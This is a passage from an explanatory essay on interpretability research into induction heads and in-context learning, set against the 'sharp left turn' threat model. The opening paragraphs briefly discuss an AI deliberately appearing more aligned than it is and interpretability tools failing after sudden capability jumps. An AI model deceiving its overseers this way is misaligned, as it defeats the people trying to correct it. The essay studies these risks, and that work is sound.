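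Developmental interpretability, which Barez and colleagues count among six main orientations in the field, turns this hope into a research programme. Researchers study how models learn by following internal structures as they form, instead of examining only the finished network. They try to detect and explain sudden changes, and perhaps to anticipate them. Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda replied to the threat model along these lines in *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming*, which is listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page. Warning signs would give researchers more time to replace their old tools, though they would not keep those tools working.

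Researchers can also try to break their tools on purpose, for example by training a small model so that a detector no longer finds a concept, then checking whether the model still uses the concept in another form. If models often reorganise how they store information, researchers will have many chances to practise on weak ones. The danger is a kind of reorganisation that first happens in a system already capable of serious harm.

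Yudkowsky expects such cases to be common. He argues that if deception, in which an AI deliberately looks more aligned than it is, appears about midway among the alignment problems of very capable systems, then about half of those problems will appear later. To study them in advance, researchers would have to predict them, reproduce them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still work when the real problems arise. This is a fair objection to relying on practice alone, but the estimate of one half depends on a guess about when deception appears relative to the other problems.

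Critics also dispute the evidence from evolution. One reader replied to Soares that AI development will resemble human evolution in some ways but not others, and that any solution to alignment will exploit at least one of the differences, so pointing to humans doesn't tell us which proposals will fail. Another noted that evolution selects behaviour directly, whereas some AI designs learn a model of the world and a set of goals separately and then plan using both. This should help alignment generalise, but not enough to solve the problem. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) reviews both sides, including the opposite claim that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

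Soares expects little further warning before the sharp left turn, and admits this is inconvenient because sceptics may have no reason to change their minds until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, as could seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without such a turn. The argument is therefore hard to test with present models, but the induction case is still a test of the narrower premise that old findings and tools fail when a model changes suddenly.

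### Where the jump happens

According to the AI Alignment Forum page, the sharp left turn happens "as an AI trains", and Soares's fictional company also sees it in a system it has been training. The induction phase change closely resembles this in form, since it is also an abrupt change during training. But Yudkowsky also worries about moving from weaker systems that are safe to study to more powerful ones, and developers may do that by building a new model.

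During one training run, the architecture stays fixed and researchers can save snapshots as often as they like. Head 5 of layer 3 is the same component before and after a jump, so they can follow it through the change. A new model has new weights and often a different number of layers and heads, and its head 5 of layer 3 has no special relation to the old model's. Findings about particular heads therefore don't carry over when developers replace a model, with or without a sudden gain in ability, so this kind of obsolescence is not evidence for a sharp left turn.

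A system can also gain abilities after training, with its weights unchanged. Soares expects many of the important gains to come from outside gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, just as people owe much of their knowledge to culture and textbooks rather than genes. An AI might accumulate notes or better ways of working, and so use the same circuits for new things.

Olsson and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour can change during use through in-context learning, so developers can't treat that behaviour as settled once training ends. They also discuss the concern that in-context learning might involve mesa-optimisation, in which a model runs an optimisation process of its own. They saw no evidence of this, and their results suggest that the main mechanism for in-context learning in small models is the much simpler induction head.

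Before the phase change, the model has no induction heads, so nobody could have understood them by studying it at that stage. A researcher could have learned how it predicted text from common word pairs and crude copying. We can ask whether this earlier explanation still holds after the phase change, and whether an explanation of the induction heads still holds after further training and in larger models. Most of the evidence in later sections concerns the induction heads.

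### Four things that could become obsolete

Suppose researchers study a model, find an induction head at head 5 of layer 3, and show that the model relies on it. They have learned several things, which could fail separately:

| What they have | Example | Evidence that it is obsolete | Evidence that it still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-level finding | The model continues repeated text by matching the current token and copying what followed it | The model now continues repeated text through a different computation | Matching and copying still explain the behaviour, whichever heads do the work |
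| Head-level finding | Head 5 of layer 3 performs this computation | Its prefix-matching score collapses, or ablating it no longer affects copying | The same head keeps its score and its effect |
| Role claim | Induction heads account for most of the token-loss difference | Ablating all of them removes a much smaller share than before | The share stays about the same |
| Methods | The prefix-matching test and ablation identify the heads that matter | The test misses important heads or selects ones that do something else on ordinary text | The same procedure finds the mechanism again, and a separate check agrees |

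If a different head takes over the same function during training, the earlier finding about which head performs it is no longer correct, but the description of the algorithm still is. An engineer who had been monitoring the original head would have to find the new one, but would know what kind of head to look for.

A claim about a circuit's role can become false even if the circuit doesn't change. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the token-loss difference is 0.4 nats and ablating the induction heads removes 0.3 of it, or 75%. If a later model reaches 0.8 nats through additional circuits and ablation still removes 0.3, the share falls to 37.5%. The heads work as before but account for much less of the model's ability, as in the brain-scanning example. A role claim also depends on how in-context learning is measured, so a result about token-loss difference doesn't automatically apply to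 few-shot accuracy.

Methods are the hardest of the four to check, because a tool can keep giving neat results after it has stopped finding what matters. The prefix-matching test gives every attention head a score, whether or not the model relies on induction for ordinary text. A better check is to ablate everything the tool found and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If most of it remains, the tool has missed something, even if its scores all look reasonable.

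Soares thinks interpretability would solve the central problem only if its tools kept working on fairly difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, the system were easy to direct towards a chosen goal, and researchers understood the system well enough to direct it. Soares doubts all three but still strongly supports building better tools.

The induction case can test only the first of these conditions, and only in an easier form. Elhage and colleagues had described induction heads in small models before Olsson and colleagues connected them to the phase change, so the later team knew what to look for. Recognising a known circuit in a new model is much easier than discovering an unknown one, and a more capable system might well depend on unknown circuits.

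## Do induction heads cause the gain in in-context learning?

The timing of the phase change cannot show that induction heads cause the gain in in-context learning, because a third change could cause both. To test for causation, researchers have to alter the heads and measure the effect on in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, and they also removed heads from trained models.

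### Making induction heads easier to form

An ordinary induction head needs an earlier head to write into each position which token came before. Olsson and colleagues built this step into the attention heads themselves. In their "smeared key" architecture, each head $h$ mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before it:

$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k^h_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\, k^h_{j-1} .$$

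Training sets the number $\alpha^h$, and the function $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The first token has no predecessor, so it keeps its own key. If $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is close to 0, the key at position 4 in the Dursley example is almost entirely the key of "urs" at position 3. A head at a later "urs" can then match position 4 and copy "leys" without using another layer.

If induction heads are the main cause of the gain, one-layer models with smeared keys should show it, and deeper models with smeared keys might show it earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, the deeper models should show part of the gain early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer models did show the gain, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and the two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. The team did not train models with smeared keys and more than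 two layers.

The result counts against the idea that the common cause is learning to combine layers, because a one-layer model with smeared keys also makes the gain. But smeared keys can also help other heads that benefit from knowing the previous token, such as a head that looks for a particular two-word phrase. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium-strength for small models and weak for large ones, which may use other mechanisms as well.

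### Removing heads from small models

Their strongest evidence comes from ablation. In every snapshot of the small models, they set each head's contribution to zero, one at a time, and measured the loss on the same 10,000 excerpts, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations. They kept the attention patterns of later heads fixed, so removing a head changed what later heads copied but not which tokens they attended to. A previous-token head can therefore seem unimportant in this test, since its main role in the circuit is to direct the induction head's attention.

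From the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads appear to account for almost all of the token-loss difference in the small models without MLPs. Removing one of the other heads usually raises the difference, but that doesn't mean the model has become better at using context. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the loss is 3.4 nats at token 50 and 3.0 at token 500, and that removing a head raises these to 3.7 and 3.2. The model predicts worse at both positions, yet the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.5. Olsson and colleagues suggest that context can make up for some of the predictions the model has lost.

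They ran no ablations on the full-scale models. Larger models have more heads to remove, and each test costs more, so the total cost grows faster than the model. They graded their best evidence for two claims as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, no MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
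| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The paper's main hypothesis is in the bottom right cell, where the authors have no causal evidence. They also extrapolate from small models to large ones, but call this an argument by analogy. Barez and colleagues are similarly cautious in the circuits case study of their 2026 survey. They cite head ablations for the attention-only model and describe the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

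An ablation removes everything a head does, which may include more than induction. In the Redwood Research replication, which used two-layer models without MLPs, idealised attention patterns reproduced almost all of the previous-token head's effect on the loss and about three quarters of the induction head's. Most of what these heads contribute in these models therefore comes from the matching that the circuit is supposed to do. But these figures are for ordinary loss and don't measure how much of the token-loss difference the idealised patterns explain.

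### Does the result extend to few-shot learning?

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean that a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues knew this but chose the token-loss difference because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They admitted this measure doesn't isolate specific behaviours, but expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average.

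Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested few-shot accuracy directly. In two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, they ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. That is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over other text. This gives later layers a more normal input than setting the output to zero would.

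In one of their tasks, the model sees four letters and has to say whether they repeat a pair, as in X H X H. The labels are "Foo" and "Bar", so the model can learn what they mean only from the examples. With ten examples, the intact Llama-3-8B got 91.3% right, where guessing would give about 50%. Its accuracy after each intervention was:

| Intervention | On 1% of heads | On 3% of heads |
|---|---|---|
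| Remove the top induction heads | 59.7% | 51.5% |
| Block only their induction pattern | 65.3% | 58.7% |
| Remove random heads from the same layers | 85.9% | 79.7% |

For the middle row, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed an earlier match. In this task those tokens were labels, colons and line breaks. Accuracy fell nearly as much as when they removed the heads, which suggests that the heads help by attending to these tokens. InternLM2-20B showed the same pattern, with mostly smaller drops.

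Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. On a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, removing 1% of the heads in Llama-3-8B cut this benefit by 63.8% when they were induction heads and by 11.8% when they were chosen at random. On a sentiment task, removing the induction heads cut the benefit by 113%, so the examples slightly reduced accuracy. Hate-speech detection was an exception. Crosbie and Shutova call induction heads a fundamental mechanism of few-shot learning, but say they can't tell from their experiments whether other mechanisms also contribute.

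### Function-vector heads

A year later, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. Suppose a prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then gives Egypt. An induction head can't copy "Cairo" because the word hasn't appeared in the prompt, but a function-vector head can pass on something like "give the capital", which the rest of the model can apply to Egypt.

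Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They scored induction with a prefix-matching test on a repeated block of 50 random tokens. The function-vector score takes more steps. For a task $t$, they first averaged the output of a head $a$ over normal prompts, each with ten examples, which gives $\bar{a}^t$. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt $\tilde{p}$ no longer demonstrated the task. Finally, they inserted the average output into the model's run on the shuffled prompt and measured how much this helped the correct answer $y$:

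$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y] .$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for $y$. A head scores highly if its usual output helps the model perform a task that the examples no longer show. In most of the models, adding the combined average output of the top-scoring 2% of heads recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling, but this failed in Pythia 2.8B.

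Function-vector heads tend to sit slightly deeper in a model than induction heads. The top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap at all in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5–15% in the rest. But the scores are correlated, and in most models the top heads of either kind rank around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score. A head can score high on both because the prefix-matching score depends on where the head attends, while the function-vector score depends on what its output does.

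The correlation complicates ablation, since removing the best induction heads may also remove heads that carry task information. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the experiment twice. They removed between 1% and 20% of heads by mean ablation and tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to choose the function-vector heads. In the first version, they removed the heads with the highest scores. Removing function-vector heads reduced performance more than removing induction heads, which still reduced it more than removing random heads. In the second version, they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa.

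With this exclusion, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly. The gap between the effects of removing induction heads and function-vector heads widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, both kinds of head mattered about equally, so a study of tiny models alone would not have shown the difference.

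### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the effect of the same ablations on the token-loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, the ranking reversed, and removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, though the gap shrank as the models grew. They think their conclusion differs from that of Olsson and colleagues mainly because the two papers used different measures.

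In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same split in three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. One was a standard transformer, one was grown by duplicating layers during training, and one ran a block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more, and removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more, again with exclusion.

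Their measurements at each position in the text help to explain why. When they removed 9% of the heads, the damage from losing induction heads kept growing with position. The damage from losing function-vector heads appeared early and then largely levelled off. The token-loss difference subtracts one position from another, so it cancels any harm that is the same at both. Some made-up numbers show the effect:

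| Heads removed | Extra loss at token 50 | Extra loss at token 500 | Fall in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 0.10 nats | 0.10 nats | 0 |
| Induction heads | 0.02 nats | 0.07 nats | 0.05 nats |

Here function-vector heads matter more at both positions, but judging by the token-loss difference, only induction heads would matter. Similarly, in the standard model that Kapl and colleagues trained, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even for predicting later tokens. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important. Those two models also relied on induction heads more than the standard one did for few-shot tasks, so how much a head matters depends partly on the model's design and training.

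In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, removing either kind of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did. This still seems at odds with the earlier work by Olsson and colleagues, who found a strong causal effect in small models, including those with MLPs. The two teams used different models, data and ablation methods, and Yin and Steinhardt exempted some heads from removal, but neither paper shows which of these differences is responsible.

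### Why the few-shot studies disagree

The choice of measure can't explain the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, because they also measured few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the earlier study also removed heads with function-vector behaviour. That may explain part of the conflict, but probably not all of it. In a model where the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads don't overlap, removing the top 1% of induction heads removes none of the heads that the exclusion is meant to protect. The explanation is most plausible if Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B have more overlap than most of the 12 models, or if heads just below the cut-off matter a lot.

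The tasks also differ. Crosbie and Shutova used classification, where the correct label usually appears in the examples, so a model can gain by copying it. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks come from a collection that also includes problems like the one about capitals, where the answer usually isn't in the prompt.

For *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters and gave it a sentiment task with five examples. It got 64.6% right when the correct label could appear among the examples, but only 2.7% when it could not. On a task about news topics, accuracy fell from 32.7% to 0.3%. A high few-shot score on classification may therefore depend heavily on copying labels, which induction heads could do.

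Induction heads matter even more when a task consists entirely of continuing a pattern. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests on synthetic token sequences that models had to learn from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. "Few-shot accuracy" is thus also too broad a category for a single claim about the role of induction heads. They seem much more important when the answer is in the prompt than when the model has to produce it from what it knows.

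### Do induction heads turn into function-vector heads?

Even if induction heads do little for some few-shot tasks in a finished model, they could have helped it learn those tasks. Yin and Steinhardt looked at eight snapshots of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Şahin and colleagues, who trained with the same settings, used about 2.1 million tokens per step. At that rate, induction heads appear after about 2.1 billion tokens, close to the phase change that Olsson and colleagues observed, and function-vector heads after about 34 billion. Both figures are rough because there were only eight snapshots.

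Induction scores rise sharply and then level off or decline a little, while function-vector scores climb slowly until the end of training. Many function-vector heads start with high induction scores, which fall as their function-vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy starts to improve at about the time induction heads appear, long before the function-vector heads are strong.

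They offer two explanations. The first is that induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism, and that the model replaces it after finding something that works better. This fits the order in which the heads appear and the fact that heads change from induction to function vectors but not the reverse. It doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. It also assumes that the earlier stage helps cause the later one, which the order alone doesn't show. A head might change function because it is at a useful depth, and the model might have built function-vector heads just as well without the induction stage.

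The second explanation is that these heads still do induction but also do something else. Their induction scores fall because their attention has to serve several purposes. This explains the correlation between the scores, but it suggests that function-vector heads without much induction should matter less. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing those heads does a lot of harm, and they favour the first explanation.

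*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) suggests a version of the second idea that may avoid this problem. It studies prompts in which every sum is one too high, so the model has to add one to the true answer. The study finds heads that are structurally similar to induction heads but write out the function "add one" instead of copying a token, with each head supplying a different part of the function. Two heads could therefore find relevant examples in the same way but take different information from them. This is only one artificial task, although the study found promising signs of the same mechanism in several model families.

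### Training a model not to copy

Yin and Steinhardt proposed testing their first explanation directly by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop. The main experiment by Şahin and colleagues comes close to this test. They trained a second model with a loss that ignored tokens the model could have predicted by copying, defined as any position $j$ where the pair $(x_{j-1}, x_j)$ had occurred earlier in the context. This removed 31.7% of the training signal and most of the reward for induction. They named the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

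| Result | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads whose prefix-matching score ever passes 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Few-shot accuracy on 34 tasks that ask for more than copying | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the correct answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A control model ignored the same number of positions, chosen at random, and repeated tokens almost as well as the ordinary model, so the reduced training signal alone can't explain the first result. The HAPAX model had no phase change. Yet when the researchers kept the answer out of the examples, the HAPAX model began to learn the few-shot tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model. Function-vector heads still formed, and removing them still hurt performance.

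The last row of the table probably makes HAPAX look better than it is. At the positions that counted in training, the next token was never one that had already followed the current token, so the model could learn to avoid copying rather than merely fail to learn it. In a few-shot prompt, where each answer usually follows a colon, avoiding copying rules out the answers already given, which helps when none of them is right. Learning to avoid copying would also explain why six of the ten heads with the best prefix-matching scores lower the probability of the token they should copy. The linguistic tasks, such as forming plurals, give a cleaner comparison because keeping the answer out of the examples makes almost no difference there. HAPAX scored 39.8% on them and the ordinary model 30.3%. Avoiding wrong answers may account for some of this lead, but it can't by itself produce the right plural.

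The experiment has other limits. The main comparison uses one training run of each 1-billion-parameter model, though two further runs and a larger pair of models gave similar results. Accuracy is low on many tasks. A stricter version also ignored near-copies, which removed over half the training signal, and its accuracy on the standard tasks was only 10.9%. HAPAX weakened induction without eliminating it, so some induction-like attention could still have helped function-vector heads form. Even so, the results make it unlikely that models need induction heads to form abruptly, as they usually do, before they can learn tasks from examples.

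### How much of the role claim survives?

The same experiment supports the original claim about the phase change. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the token-loss difference for the ordinary model using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th, the sudden jump disappeared. This extends the link between copying and the jump to a 1-billion-parameter model with MLPs, much larger than the models in which Olsson and colleagues could remove heads. It doesn't identify the individual heads responsible, but the model that lost the jump also lost nearly all of its strong induction heads.

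We can therefore be fairly confident that induction heads cause most of the sudden rise in the token-loss difference. In fully trained large models, ablations show that induction heads still contribute to this difference, usually more than function-vector heads do, but they don't show that induction heads account for most of it. The broader hypothesis that induction heads perform most in-context learning in large models has not held up. Function-vector heads matter much more on few-shot tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt.

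This correction came mainly from a second measure and better controls, and only partly from changes in the models. The token-loss difference never measured how models learn tasks from examples. The models do change during training, since function-vector heads appear long after the phase change. But Yin and Steinhardt removed heads from finished models, so their ablations don't show how much few-shot learning depended on induction heads earlier in training.

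## Why does the circuit form suddenly?

Gradient descent changes a model's weights only slightly at each step, so it isn't obvious why induction heads form abruptly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training examples contributed most to their formation and found that helpful examples turned up at a steady rate throughout training, even though the heads' scores jumped. This suggests that a burst of unusually helpful text didn't cause the jump. When the researchers replaced the most helpful examples in the window where the heads emerged, helpful examples from earlier or later in training also worked better than random ones. The heads even kept developing when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the window. The text seems to push the model steadily in one direction, so the suddenness has to come from how the model responds.

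Most explanations start from the fact that the parts of the circuit are useful only together. In the Dursley example, the previous-token head's mark at position 4 doesn't improve any prediction until a later head uses it. A head that can match "urs" to such marks is useless until the marks exist, and finding position 4 helps only if the head can also raise the logit for the "leys" it finds there. Gradient descent strengthens each part according to how much a slightly stronger version would lower the current loss, which is almost nothing when all the parts are weak.

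### A toy calculation

An illustration with only three numbers shows the effect. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the previous-token step, the matching and the copying. Suppose the output of the circuit is their product, which should equal 1, so that the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,(1 - abc)^2 .$$

If we treat training as continuous, gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = bc\,(1 - abc) ,$$

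so $a$ grows slowly while $b$ or $c$ is weak. If all three start at the same value $x$, they stay equal, and the equations become

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,(1 - x^3)^2, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = x^2\,(1 - x^3) .$$

Starting from $x = 0.1$, training goes as follows:

| Time | Strength of each part | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.04 |

The loss falls from 0.50 to 0.38 in about 8.1 time units, then to 0.04 in about 1.4 more. During the first stage each strength grows fivefold, but their product only reaches 0.125, so the loss falls only modestly. At its fastest, the loss falls about 1,000 times as quickly as at the start. The drop is abrupt even on a linear time axis, although the equations contain no discontinuity.

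The wait is much longer when $x$ starts smaller. While $x$ is small, $dx/dt$ is close to $x^2$, so growing from $x_0$ to 0.5 takes about $1/x_0 - 2$ time units. Starting from 0.01, that growth takes about 98 units, but the fall that follows still takes about 1.4.

Now suppose that some of the parts are perfect from the beginning, with a strength of 1, and only the others have to grow. The loss then takes this long to reach 0.04:

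| Parts that still have to grow | Starting from 0.1 | Starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 9.5 | 99.5 |
| Two | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| One | 1.2 | 1.3 |

When only one part has to grow, the loss falls fastest at the start and there is no plateau. When two parts have to grow, they grow exponentially while they are small, so starting them ten times weaker lengthens the plateau by only about 2.3 time units. With three parts, the same change makes the plateau about ten times as long.

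### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on small two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each training sequence contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model has to give that character's label. The researchers assigned the labels at random from five options in every sequence, so memorising which label goes with which character doesn't help.

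Guessing among the five labels would give 20% accuracy. The model soon reached about 50% and stayed there for a long time, because it had learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence but not to tell which was correct. Then its accuracy jumped to 99.99% as the second-layer heads came to attend to the correct label. The model also did well on characters it had never seen and on pairs of labels it had never seen together.

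To find out what caused the delay, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they supplied the correct result of certain steps in the model's computation while gradient descent trained the rest of the model. Clamping can show how one part of a model affects the development of another, whereas ablating heads in saved snapshots only shows what the model relies on at that moment. They kept only one second-layer head active so that they had a single induction head to explain.

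| What the researchers supplied | How the rest of the model learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 training steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step, including copying that token's identity | A plateau, then a change lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 steps |
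| The previous-token step and the copying | A nearly exponential fall in the loss |
| The previous-token step and the matching | A smooth exponential fall in the loss |

The plateau disappears when only the matching or only the copying is left to learn, as in the last row of the toy calculation. Singh and colleagues conclude that the previous-token step, the matching and the copying interact to produce the sudden change. Researchers had often assumed that copying was easy and focused on how the head finds the right token. They also commonly use attention to the previous token as a sign that an induction circuit is forming, but supplying that attention perfectly, as in the second row, barely sped up the rest.

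The same method explains why some data delay the jump. When Singh and colleagues used more kinds of characters, the matching took longer to learn but the copying didn't, presumably because the model had more characters to tell apart. With more labels, and so more possible outputs to produce, only the copying took longer. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not train any language models to check.

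### A cliff in the loss

In a transformer, the strengths of the parts don't simply multiply. They pass through softmax functions, one inside another, which can make the change even sharper. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, worked this out for a similar task with $N = 8$ pairs of items and labels in each sequence and $M = 32$ possible labels. Reddy first trained a two-layer attention model with an MLP classifier on top, then boiled its behaviour down to three numbers. In this reduced model, $\beta$ sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it, $\alpha$ sets how strongly the final item matches its earlier copy, and $\xi$ sets how strongly the classifier responds to a label that receives attention. The first two combine as

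$$y = \alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + N}, \qquad g = \frac{e^{y} - 1}{e^{y} + 2N},$$

where $g$ is how much more attention the correct label gets than any other token. With $N = 8$, setting $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0$ gives $g = 0.04$, and setting $\beta = 5$ and $\alpha = 0$ gives exactly zero. Setting both to 5 gives 0.87.

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\!\Bigl(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-\xi g} + (M-N)\,e^{-\xi g'}\Bigr), \qquad g' = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y} + 2N} .$$

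The term with $N-1$ covers the wrong labels that appear in the sequence, and the term with $M-N$ covers the labels that don't. All three numbers start at zero, where the loss is $\ln 32 \approx 3.5$. There, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have no gradient, because changing the attention has no effect while the classifier doesn't use its output, so only $\xi$ can grow. The final item attends evenly to everything in the sequence, which is enough for the classifier to learn that the answer is one of the labels present. This can lower the loss to $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$ and raise accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The plateau at 50% in the experiment by Singh and colleagues looks like the same stage with two labels to choose from instead of eight.

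As $\xi$ grows, $\alpha$ begins to get a gradient, and as $\alpha$ grows, so does $\beta$. Each increase makes the others more valuable, until the loss drops abruptly at what Reddy calls a cliff. The full model's attention fits this account. Just before the jump, its first layer still attended evenly to all earlier tokens, and attention to the previous token appeared only at the jump.

The slow stage seems to be more than a delay. At the start, the loss falls as $\xi$ grows at a rate of

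$$\frac{M - N}{M\,(2N + 1)} ,$$

which is about 0.044 here but zero if $M = N$. If every label appears in every sequence, knowing which labels are present tells the model nothing, and there is no easy first step. Reddy trained a simplified network on such sequences, with a bare induction head feeding the classifier, and only two of six runs learned to use the context. The other four settled on a worse solution. Six runs are few, but the full model didn't learn reliably from such sequences either, and the equations predict the same split, with some starting points leading to an induction head and others to a poor solution.

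### Does a simpler solution help or get in the way?

Another study suggests that simple strategies can delay the circuit's formation. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from random Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each sequence comes from a new chain with two or three possible tokens, so the model has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

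Suppose a sequence so far reads A B A B A B A. Judging only by how common each token is, A is the better guess, since it makes up four of the seven tokens. But every earlier A is followed by B. If the current token is $i$, the best estimate of the probability that $j$ comes next is roughly

$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$, $N_i$ is the number of times anything has followed $i$, and $k$ is the number of possible tokens. Here that gives B a probability of $(3+1)/(3+2)$, or 80%. A version of the induction head that attends to every token that has followed an A, and so counts them, can compute this.

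The models started by giving every token the same probability, then quickly moved to counting single tokens. They stayed close to that strategy for a long time before the loss dropped again and they switched to counting pairs. Edelman and colleagues confirmed this order by comparing the model's predictions with those of each strategy throughout training. A one-layer model never switched to counting pairs. When the next token depended on the previous two, the models went through four stages, the uniform start and one for each kind of count. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) notes that later theory treats such intermediate solutions as near-stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes, which would explain why models stay there so long.

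To see whether counting single tokens helps or hurts, the researchers trained other models on chains where all tokens are about equally common, so that single-token counts carry no information. These models learned pair counting much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. Counting single tokens therefore seems to slow the learning of pair counting. But changing the chains might also make pairs easier to learn in some other way, and the researchers claim only that the simple strategy *may* delay the better one.

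They also analysed a simplified model with one set of weights for how far back the first layer attends and another for which tokens the second layer matches. After one step of gradient descent, the second layer already leans towards matching identical tokens. The first layer wrongly leans towards the current token and starts to favour the previous token only at the next step, once the second layer has improved. If the second layer changes slowly, the model relies on counts of single tokens in the meantime.

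The analysis predicts that, on the way to the right solution, the first layer should also favour looking back three tokens, five tokens and so on, although only looking back one is useful. The researchers found this pattern in the full transformers too, shortly before the final drop in the loss. This is good evidence that the analysis describes something real, because nobody would expect the pattern from the task alone. But the stripped-down model spent little or no time counting single tokens, so it doesn't fully explain the plateau.

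The two studies can both be right. In Reddy's task, the simple strategy trains the classifier to respond to labels in the context, which the induction circuit also needs. In the Markov chains, the simple strategy leads the first layer to attend to the current token, and the model then has to unlearn this. A simple strategy should help the circuit form when the circuit can reuse what the model has learned, and delay it when a part they share has learned the wrong behavior. Language probably contains simple patterns of both kinds. Edelman and colleagues leave open which of them matter in real training.

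### Why longer contexts make the wait longer

These accounts reduce a model to a few numbers without proving that the other weights don't matter. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) came closer to proving this for a two-layer model that is given $N$ item-label pairs and has to output the label of one of the items. If items, labels and positions are vectors of length $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 280,000 for $D = 100$. They proved that if all the weights start at zero and every training step uses the whole data distribution, 19 numbers describe the weights throughout training.

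The proof uses symmetry. The task depends only on which items match, so rotating all the item vectors in the same way doesn't change it. The average gradient therefore cannot favour any particular direction, and most of the possible patterns in the weights never develop.

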